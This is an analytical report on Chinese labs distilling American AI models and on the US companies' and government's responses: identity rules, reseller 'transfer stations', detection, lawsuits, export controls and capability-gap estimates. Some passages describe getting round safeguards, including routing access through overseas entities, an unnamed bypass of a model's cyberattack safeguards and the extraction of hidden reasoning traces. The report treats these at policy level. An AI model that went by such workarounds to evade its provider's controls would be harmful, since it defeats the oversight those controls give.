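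But monitoring works only after the customer has received some answers. In June 2026, OpenAI suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation and informed the US government, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units*. If the suspicion was right, Alibaba kept whatever it had collected. OpenAI disclosed the suspension only after the newspaper contacted it, as OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* notes, so outsiders can't tell how often it has caught customers this way.

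Google admitted that geographical limits alone can't stop sophisticated users, and Anthropic has the same difficulty with its stricter rule. In July 2026 Anthropic stepped up detection after reports that companies including Ant Group and ByteDance had accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services, according to *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft's Azure as one of those services. Customers of a cloud service sign up with the cloud company, which probably knows more about who owns them than Anthropic does, so enforcement of Anthropic's rule there depends on the cloud company's checks.

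### Transfer stations

Customers excluded by these rules can turn to transfer stations, which hold accounts with American companies and sell access to people who can't open their own. Some stations also sell their customers' conversation logs to model makers.

The buyers seem to be mostly ordinary users. A programmer in Shanghai who wants Claude Code for a shopping app cannot buy it from Anthropic. 新智元 reports that the largest Chinese companies rarely use transfer stations because they don't want to expose their core code, business plans or algorithms.

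That reluctance makes sense for programming, but less so for distillation. A request to fix a bug in a lab's training software could reveal a great deal to the reseller, whereas a list of olympiad problems reveals almost nothing. A lab might therefore use transfer stations to collect training data while keeping its engineers away from them. In February 2026, OpenAI claimed that accounts associated with DeepSeek staff used third-party routers, which would be consistent with this.

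SCSP cautions that the existence of a transfer station does not prove that every customer is distilling. But the few that do may still account for much of the traffic. A hypothetical transfer station might serve 5,000 programmers who each send 100 requests a day, and one lab that collects 640,000 answers a day, the average rate Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. The lab would be one of 5,001 customers but would send 56% of the requests. Interviews with customers would therefore turn up hardly any distillers, even though most of the traffic was distillation.

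Transfer stations weaken any rule based on identity because the AI company checks the account holder, not the person who wrote the request, whom the rule is meant to exclude. Even if Anthropic verified every ID and traced every chain of ownership correctly, it would learn only about the reseller or whoever opened the reseller's accounts. Better identity checks would raise the reseller's costs, and probably its prices. A programmer paying out of pocket would notice higher prices long before a company that saves millions by not generating its own training data.

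### How the companies defend their models, and what it costs honest users

Identity checks can fail, so American companies also look for behaviour that many accounts share, such as similar prompts or coordinated timing. But few accounts are used for distillation, so even an accurate detector can flag many innocent users.

Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, about as many as Anthropic reported in the Alibaba case. Its detector catches 99% of the distillers' accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. It would flag 24,750 distillers' accounts and 9,975 honest ones, so 29% of the flagged accounts would be honest. Checking for links between accounts can lower that share, since honest users rarely coordinate with hundreds of strangers. But a team of engineers with similar tools and working hours might look a little like a coordinated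 group.

If the company closes a flagged account, the owner at least knows and can appeal. The three US agencies have suggested giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers instead. That could spoil a student model without warning its maker, but an honest engineer flagged by mistake would see only that Claude had become worse at debugging, and could end up with errors in their software.

Hiding reasoning traces removes some of the most useful training data, as the *SERA* experiments suggest, but it hides them from all customers, including those who want to know why a model gave a wrong answer. Companies often provide a summary instead, which helps these customers but may leave out the step that went wrong.

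Companies can also warn each other, so that an operator caught by one can't just move to the next. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from early April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. The three companies and Microsoft founded this non-profit in 2023 to work on AI safety. The paper objects that policing distillation was not part of the forum's stated purpose. Sharing warnings can also harm users, because one company's mistake can spread if the others treat its warning as proof.

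The identity checks provide the clearest signs of harm to honest users. In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). EconoTimes describes one Chinese passport holder whom Anthropic approved on 31 October, then reviewed again and shut out on 12 November, while others who showed Chinese passports kept their accounts. Some people lost access partway through work with Claude Code.

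As announced, Anthropic's location and ownership rules do not depend on a person's nationality. A Chinese citizen who lives in Paris and works for a French company should be eligible. Anthropic may have closed these accounts for other reasons, such as earlier use from China, and nobody else can check the users' complaints. But by 12 November Anthropic had not said how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed, so it is impossible to estimate its error rate.

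Anthropic has also lost some goodwill through secrecy. After criticism of Claude Code's hidden check for signs of use from China, an Anthropic employee said the company would remove the check in the next version, according to 新智元. Honest customers had reason to object even if the check never misidentified them, because a coding agent can read their files and they had to trust it to do only what Anthropic disclosed.

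### What an American company could sue over

The companies have a surprisingly weak legal position against what they call theft. Contract law is the most natural basis for a claim. Anthropic's commercial terms include its supported regions policy, so a customer who breaks the policy also breaks the contract, whether or not it trains a model.

But a contract binds only those who agree to it, and a lab that buys answers from a transfer station may never have accepted Anthropic's terms, even though the reseller did. A lab that opened fraudulent accounts itself would be easier to sue, but Anthropic would have to prove who was behind the accounts and collect damages from a company with most of its assets in China. Alibaba is a more promising target than Moonshot because it is listed in New York.

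American courts don't always enforce such terms either. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a lawsuit by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected public posts from its site. The judge reasoned that X was trying to use its terms to create a private copyright system over text its users had written. A Chinese lab could argue that Anthropic is doing much the same with Claude's answers, although those go only to the user who asks, while the posts on X were public.

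Copyright offers OpenAI and Anthropic little help. A US appeals court ruled in 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, and Claude's answers often have none. Both companies also assign any rights in their models' answers to customers who follow their terms. Even if the answers were protected, a student model that learned Claude's way of solving problems without reproducing its text might not infringe the copyright.

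Trade-secret law is more promising, but uncertain. A company can't easily call an answer secret after showing it to a paying customer, and federal law allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, though not to obtain it by deception. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that collecting millions of insurance quotes with automated software could be misappropriation even though anyone could look up a single quote. Distillation through an API is fairly similar. A claim would be stronger still if a lab used false accounts to extract reasoning traces, because Anthropic tries to keep those hidden.

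Scholars at Fudan University say there is no clear precedent on whether distilling a competitor's model infringes its intellectual property, which is one reason to be careful with the word "theft".

Cheung reports that Han Shuo, a scholar at Xiangtan University in China, examined the terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and concluded that their clauses against distillation are practically unenforceable. Han argues that copyright protects how something is expressed, not what it does, and that distillation takes what the model does. This is a good answer to a copyright claim, but it doesn't answer a contract claim, because people can promise not to do things that copyright law allows. The clauses are hard to enforce mainly for practical reasons, such as false names, resellers and defendants in another country.

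Han also proposes that Beijing create a compulsory licence that would let Chinese companies distil foreign models for a set fee, even if the foreign company refused. This might protect a lab from a lawsuit in China, but it would not give the lab access to the model's outputs. Compulsory licences work well for patents because the patent describes the invention and a local factory can make it, whereas Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls.

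### Bills, sanctions and what they would catch

Congress has considered filling the gap. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283), which would name and sanction distillers. The committee passed it by a wide margin alongside bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Fudan University. There is no sign that it has since become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

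The administration may not need a new law to sanction Chinese labs. Bessent threatened sanctions in July, and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since 2023, already provides for them against foreigners who knowingly take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft threatens national security or the economy. But using that law would mean treating a model's outputs as trade secrets, which no court has clearly done. The government wouldn't have to prove its case at trial first, so it could sanction a lab on evidence like that in the joint advisory. Treasury does not appear to have sanctioned any lab for distillation so far.

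Others want Washington to control the service itself, as it already controls chips. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations criticised the White House for talking about beating China in AI while neglecting export controls, which McGuire considers the most effective way to do it. Controls on the service would bind OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, so the strictest company would no longer lose customers to its rivals. They would do less to stop transfer stations, which already break the companies' rules.

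Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, proposes punishing fraudulent distillation campaigns without banning distillation itself. Fedasiuk argues that a ban could not be enforced, because anyone who legitimately receives a model's answers can turn them into training data, and that it would protect two or three frontier labs at the expense of every other developer. Fedasiuk expects that stopping the fraudulent campaigns would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

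Developers of open models have good reason to prefer the narrower rule. In 2023 Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. They released it for research only, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models. Berkeley's Vicuna was trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, so its developers did not need to query OpenAI's models for that data. Both projects could be covered by a law that defined theft as training on a closed model's outputs without permission. A law limited to the use of false accounts or hidden identities would exclude them and still apply to most of what Anthropic alleges.

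The narrower rule has a gap. Suppose Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary opened an OpenAI account in its own name, paid its bills and used the model's answers to train Qwen. It would have broken OpenAI's terms without deceiving anyone about who it was. Whether a fraud law would apply might depend on what it had told OpenAI about its plans.

### The companies' own training data

Many critics think American labs are in no position to complain. After Anthropic's February accusations, Elon Musk wrote, "How dare they steal the stuff Anthropic stole from human coders??" The US agencies later said Chinese companies had distilled models from four companies, including Musk's xAI.

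Fudan's scholars make the comparison more carefully. In Anthropic's dispute with authors, a California court ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the claims over roughly 7 million pirated copies go ahead. American labs have therefore benefited from the principle that a model may learn from text without its author's consent, yet they now object when Chinese models learn from text generated by American models.

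Anthropic can reply that its complaint is about broken promises and false accounts, which fair use does not excuse. But Reddit made a similar complaint against Anthropic in a June 2025 lawsuit, alleging that it took users' posts to train Claude in breach of the site's terms and continued after saying it would stop. Anthropic disputes the claims. If Reddit is right, the two cases are uncomfortably similar, although anyone with a browser can read Reddit's posts, while Anthropic never offered Claude to the Chinese labs.

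The inconsistency is more relevant to what the law should be than to judging what Chinese labs did. If Congress protects the outputs of AI models more strongly than the human writing those models learned from, authors and websites will reasonably ask for the same protection, which might be very expensive for American labs.

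## What happened when access was tightened

Chinese labs' access to American models has narrowed three times since September 2025. That month, Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies abroad. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models for 18 days. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. If Chinese labs relied heavily on these models, their progress should have slowed after each change. These were natural experiments rather than controlled ones, so anything else that changed at the same time can hide their effect or be mistaken for it.

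### The gap after September 2025

Epoch AI measures the capability gap with its Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on one scale even if they have not all taken the same tests. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains the statistics. Each model *m* has a single ability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. Epoch AI looks for the values that best predict all the known scores, roughly like this:

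$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b\,(C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A steep slope means the benchmark separates models of similar ability well.

By this measure every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag at seven months, with a range of four to 14. The table lists leading Chinese models from before and after Anthropic's rule of 4 September 2025, each with the first American model to score at least as high and the time between the two releases. The scores come from a later version of Epoch AI's data, except Kimi K3's, which scaling01 calculated from preliminary results.

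| Chinese model | Released | ECI score | First American model to reach it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 (April 2025) | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 145.6 | o3 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 8.0 |
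| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 155.5 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 5.3 |

The lag more than doubled between July and December 2025, but this is weak evidence that the rule had an effect. A model released in November was probably well into its training when Anthropic announced the rule, and Chinese scores were clearly rising again by January. The lag also varies for reasons unrelated to progress. GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days apart, and their scores differ by less than the margin of error. Yet GLM-5.1 is eight months behind and K2.6 is five, because GLM-5.1 only matched GPT-5 while K2.6 passed it.

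The choice of dates matters just as much. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, and Epoch AI records both dates. Counting from the announcement adds almost four months to the gap in each of the first three rows. Measured that way, the gap halves between December and January, whereas a successful restriction should widen it.

There is no sign of a lasting change after September 2025, but that doesn't mean Chinese labs can do without Claude, because many of them seem to have kept using it despite the rule. The three US agencies allege that Alibaba and MiniMax distilled Claude in late 2025. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, a year after the rule, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot. OpenAI and Google also kept selling to some Chinese-owned firms.

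On the popular Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since sometime between August and October 2025. scaling01 thinks distillation could be a reason, but also suggests that following is easier than leading, that the index's tests are easy to train for, and that the two fastest Chinese labs may have been lucky.

### Three months behind, or five

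More recent estimates mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because Chinese labs make the best open-weight models. From January 2026 into the spring, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest figure for the lag, which was 93 days on 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model that day was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is made for comparisons over time. The lag is counted from the day Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

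Epoch AI's estimate of seven months and Raschka's of three don't show that the gap has more than halved, because they come from different indexes, and the choice of index can change the answer by months. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, while Raschka put it 95 days behind on the Progress Index. The Intelligence Index gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, which suit K3. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3's preliminary results were below those of GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

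In June, Dborin (2026), founder of the AI company Doubleword, extended the Intelligence Index trend in *Prediction* and projected that the gap would close on 3 December. Raschka ended up publishing the figure of 93 days on that date. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously. Across 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag the best closed models by 4.4 months. It bases this on the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. At that lag, the best closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models do. If a closed model can complete a 12-hour task, an open one can complete a task of about seven hours.

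These broader measures agree fairly well on a gap of four to five months for the first three quarters of 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using a single set of benchmarks for every period, because each benchmark reflects what mattered when it was written. This is another reason to distrust small changes in the gap.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

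The June 2026 order came after US officials concluded that someone had bypassed the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. It had nothing to do with distillation. RANE traces the decision to a report by Amazon. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the letter at 5:21 that afternoon. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including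 Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Commerce eased the order on 26 June for approved organisations, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

#### Whether an answer is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two legal provisions behind the order. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second provision is an odd basis for the order, because it concerns military intelligence services in certain countries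 and the order covered all foreigners.

A more basic problem is that someone who sends Claude a question and reads the answer never receives the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it had none.

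Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce might use distillation to argue that access amounts to handing over the technology, since customers can train another model on the answers. The essay says the argument would probably fail, because skilled people can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Lawfare describes a narrower theory, under which particular answers, such as those that help with a cyberattack, could themselves be controlled technology.

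An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. In July the head of Commerce's export control bureau told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). If the courts agree that no review is needed, Commerce could cut off a model again within hours.

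#### What followed, and why it proves little

Chinese labs lost less than the order's scope suggests. Anthropic already refused to serve them, and Fable had been on sale for only three days. A lab with disguised accounts could still use Opus 4.8, so it lost only Fable's advantage over it.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 while Fable was offline. David Sacks, by then a former White House official, said GLM-5.2 was as good as the American models "currently available". The gap between publicly available Chinese and American models had shrunk partly because Fable was still offline and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was delayed.

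Reuters' Chen and Soni reported that, according to some experts, the curbs and OpenAI's delay had increased demand for GLM-5.2. It cost about a sixth as much to use as the leading American models and ranked above Anthropic's models on OpenRouter. The clearest effect of the shutdown was thus on customers rather than on research. Z.ai must have done most of the work on GLM-5.2 before the order, so the model's quality shows that a substitute was ready, but not how a lab would fare after a long period without Fable.

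Eighteen days is also far too short to affect any measure of progress. By scaling01's estimate, Moonshot's models were gaining 13.8 ECI points a year. Suppose that losing Fable made its research a fifth slower:

$$0.2 \times 13.8 \times \frac{18}{365} \approx 0.14 \text{ points}$$

scaling01's 90% confidence interval for Kimi K3 is 4.3 points wide, about 30 times as much. A slowdown of a fifth would have to last a year and a half before the loss was as large as that interval. So even the 15 months since September 2025 could hide a serious loss.

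### The stronger defences of late 2026

The best evidence that tighter access has slowed Chinese labs is a Reuters report of 26 November, carried in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but fell behind schedule. A person familiar with the matter said this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. Another source, familiar with Moonshot, said the safeguards had slowed that lab's work too.

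The same report covers a new US rule on chips, which is easy to confuse with the restrictions on model access. The table separates what had already happened from what the sources feared.

| Reported effect | Cause given | Status in late November |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 misses its November release | Partly safeguards against distillation | Had happened |
| Moonshot's work slows | Safeguards against distillation | Had happened |
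| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | Chip rule | Possible |
| Moonshot's major releases come every 12 months or more instead of every six | Complete loss of overseas computing | Possible |

Only the first two rows are evidence about reliance on American models. The chip rule took effect on 19 November, after the delay had begun, so it can explain little of the delay unless data centres turned Chinese customers away in advance.

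The sources are anonymous, and for each lab the claim about safeguards rests on one person. Blaming American safeguards for a missed deadline is also more flattering than admitting to a failed training run. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Z.ai's previous models, and a jump of that size could easily cause delays. But people close to Z.ai and Moonshot had little reason to invent the claim about safeguards, because making it meant admitting, when Washington was threatening sanctions, that the labs were distilling American models.

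If the account is right, distillation was part of both labs' normal work, and losing some of it set them back. The setback so far looks modest. Before the chip rule, Z.ai hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, only about a month late, and the safeguards were just one cause of the delay. On 23 November it released a stopgap, GLM-5.4, which reuses an older 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a redesign made it as good as models three or four times as large.

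As OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's latest ones, according to Constantin. Moonshot's slowdown is therefore partly due to switching between American models, and losing access to all of them would presumably slow it more.

### The rule on overseas chips

Chinese labs cannot freely import the best American chips, but they have been able to rent them in other countries. The November rule is meant to stop this. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, suppliers of American chips to a data centre abroad now need a licence if the centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

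DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million GPU hours, which would take about five months on 750 similar chips. The limit therefore allows a lab to train a model of the kind that led China's field at the end of 2024. But Kimi K3 has more than four times as many parameters as V3 and probably needed far more computing.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on computing power it rents abroad. Cornelißen cites a report in The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to K3. If Moonshot lost all of them, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about mid-2027. Moonshot has been looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

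Z.ai has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Comparing it with Moonshot could help separate the effects of the two restrictions. If Moonshot now falls much further behind schedule than Z.ai, chips are the likelier cause, but if both are late by similar amounts, the safeguards become a better explanation. The comparison would be rough, since Reuters' source expects the rule to delay Z.ai as well.

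### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two strong models from the second half of 2026 seem to contradict the idea that Chinese labs need American ones. Z.ai announced one of them, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. The model used the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai wrote that "scaling post-training is all we did". Z.ai credited more environments, more varied tasks and more computing. Lambert argues in Interconnects that distillation is not the main reason for Z.ai's success, because a lab can't simply distil environments, the software that runs them at scale or the methods for combining them.

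This is good evidence that Z.ai is skilled at RL. It is weaker evidence that the company used no American teacher model, because a teacher's answers would be used in post-training. The US agencies allege that Z.ai was distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, just before it released GLM-5.3. An unchanged base model rules out new pre-training as a source of the improvement, but it doesn't show how much came from Z.ai's own RL and how much from Claude's or GPT's answers.

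The timing is a bigger problem, because GLM-5.3 shows what Z.ai could do while access was still fairly open. In August, Lambert mentioned a recent paper that had found simple ways to extract frontier models' reasoning traces, and was puzzled that American labs had not fixed the weakness sooner. Anthropic added its safeguards against such extraction in October.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, and by Raschka's measure it was closer to the frontier when Moonshot published its weights than K3 had been. But Moonshot must have collected most of its training data before the new safeguards could have had much effect. The first proper test of those safeguards will be models whose post-training began in the last months of 2026. They will probably appear in 2027, when the chip rule will also affect the results.

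### Why the gap is a poor measure of reliance

Better timing would not solve every problem, because the public gap depends on when companies release models as well as on when they finish them. Suppose *G* is the real gap between the dates when an American and a Chinese lab finish equally good models. If they then wait *w*ᵤₛ and *w*꜀ₙ before releasing them, the gap that outsiders measure is

$$L = G + w_{\text{CN}} - w_{\text{US}}$$

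If the American lab waits three months to release a finished model and the Chinese lab waits one week, a measured gap of three months means a real gap of nearly six. If American labs start testing their models for longer before release, the measured gap shrinks even though no Chinese model has improved.

Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, but the public didn't get its close relative Fable 5 until June. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably releases its models within days of finishing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. Lambert considers this difference the largest single reason Chinese labs seem to stay at the frontier.

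Labs can also train their models for particular benchmarks. Lambert says companies across the industry buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, and that Z.ai has an extra reason to care because its scores affect its share price. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of that skill, putting it ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. But on a broader set of cyber tests, it performed at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, Epoch AI's Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

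Even a perfect measurement of the gap would not show what causes it. A lab that only copied American models would stay a steady distance behind them, since it could start only when each new one came out, but so would an independent lab that had started later and worked at the same pace. The two labs would begin to differ only after losing access, and then only slowly.

The gap is also a backward-looking measure. Kimi K3 matched American models from about five months earlier, but scaling01 expected Moonshot to take nearly nine months, until late December 2026, to match Mythos Preview. Any harm from the autumn's safeguards would first appear as a delay in matching today's American models, and nobody can measure that delay yet.

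Computing power also makes the effect of tighter access harder to measure. Chinese labs rented powerful chips abroad while Anthropic was trying to shut them out, and the extra computing may have made up for some of what they lost. From November 2026, changes in computing power could instead make the access restrictions look more effective than they are. If the gap widens in 2027, either policy could be given the credit.

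Access to American technology is not enough to produce a leading open-weight model. Amazon can buy Nvidia's best chips and is a major investor in Anthropic. But Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's.

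## Whether model access becomes a chokepoint when AI does the research

Losing Claude Code would slow a Chinese lab's programmers a little. The loss would be much greater if AI models did most of the work of designing the next models. The company with the best model would then also have the best tool for AI research, and could refuse to let rivals use it.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that global networks tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can use it as a chokepoint, by shutting others out, and as a "panopticon", by watching what passes through. One of the paper's examples is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012, under American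 and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

Anthropic can see much of what a lab is working on while the lab uses Claude. It can also close the lab's accounts, but it would then learn nothing more from the lab.

Claude is also a weaker hub than SWIFT. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses its connection to thousands of other banks, whereas an engineer in Beijing can switch from Claude to GLM without anyone else having to switch. The provider's power therefore depends almost entirely on how much better its model is than the alternatives.

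The argument that model access will become a chokepoint rests on five premises:

1. AI does a large share of AI research.
2. The best AI researchers are American models.
3. American companies or the US government can deny access to them.
4. The substitutes are clearly worse.
5. Denial costs Chinese labs more than it costs the United States.

### How much of the research AI does

The best outside evidence comes from a study of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's records and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance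 with about 80% of the acceleration.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

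Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report on its new model, by contrast found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

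The lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious a few weeks later. He told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a significant factor in the lab's stronger position (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). The two statements could both be true, because AI can contribute a lot to recent gains without raising the overall pace if progress would otherwise have slowed down. The earlier statement also came from a safety report, which assesses whether a model has become dangerous, whereas the head of a lab talking to a financial newspaper has reason to make its progress sound fast.

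METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

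AI time horizons seem to be much shorter at work than METR's data suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from that data with OpenAI's and Google's records of how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

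Models are weakest where research depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning (RL) has made models good at coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was right.

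AI already does a large share of the programming at leading labs but makes a much smaller share of the decisions. A Chinese lab without access to American models is at little disadvantage in work that no model can yet do.

### What a few months' lag is worth

American models have led Epoch AI's index since 2023, so there is little doubt about who has the best AI researchers. It is harder to say how much the lead matters. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, a lag of *L* months means that the leading model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

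$$2^{L/3.6}$$

A model three months behind can complete tasks about 1.8 times shorter than the leading model can, and a model six months behind, about 3.2 times shorter. When the best American model can complete a 27-hour task half the time, a Chinese model three months behind can complete a task of about 15 hours at the same success rate, and one six months behind can complete a task of about eight and a half hours.

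These factors are larger than Mozilla's figure, which put American models 1.74 times ahead at a lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla's numbers imply that task length doubles about every five and a half months. At METR's newer pace, the same lag gives a factor of 2.3, so a constant lag in months means a larger gap in task length as progress speeds up.

Some of the doubts about METR's method make little difference to the conversion. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A change of that size would leave the factor for three months between 1.7 and 1.9.

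However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This is a bigger problem for comparisons of early models than for today's, whose horizons are well beyond that range. Naam's figures are more troubling, because if horizons grow more slowly at work than on METR's tasks, a three-month lag means a gap of less than a factor of 1.8.

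Even a factor of 1.8 may be tolerable. An engineer can split a 27-hour task in half and check the work in between, so using the weaker model means extra supervision, which Chinese labs have plenty of engineers to provide. Software can do some of the splitting too. Fedasiuk describes Moonshot's "agent swarms", in which many copies of a model work on parts of a job, as a homegrown capability.

Chinese models also come closer to American ones in some skills than in others. RANE describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as almost as proficient as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. A lab that mainly needs one narrow skill may find a Chinese model that is nearly as good at it.

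### Why a better agent matters more as automation grows

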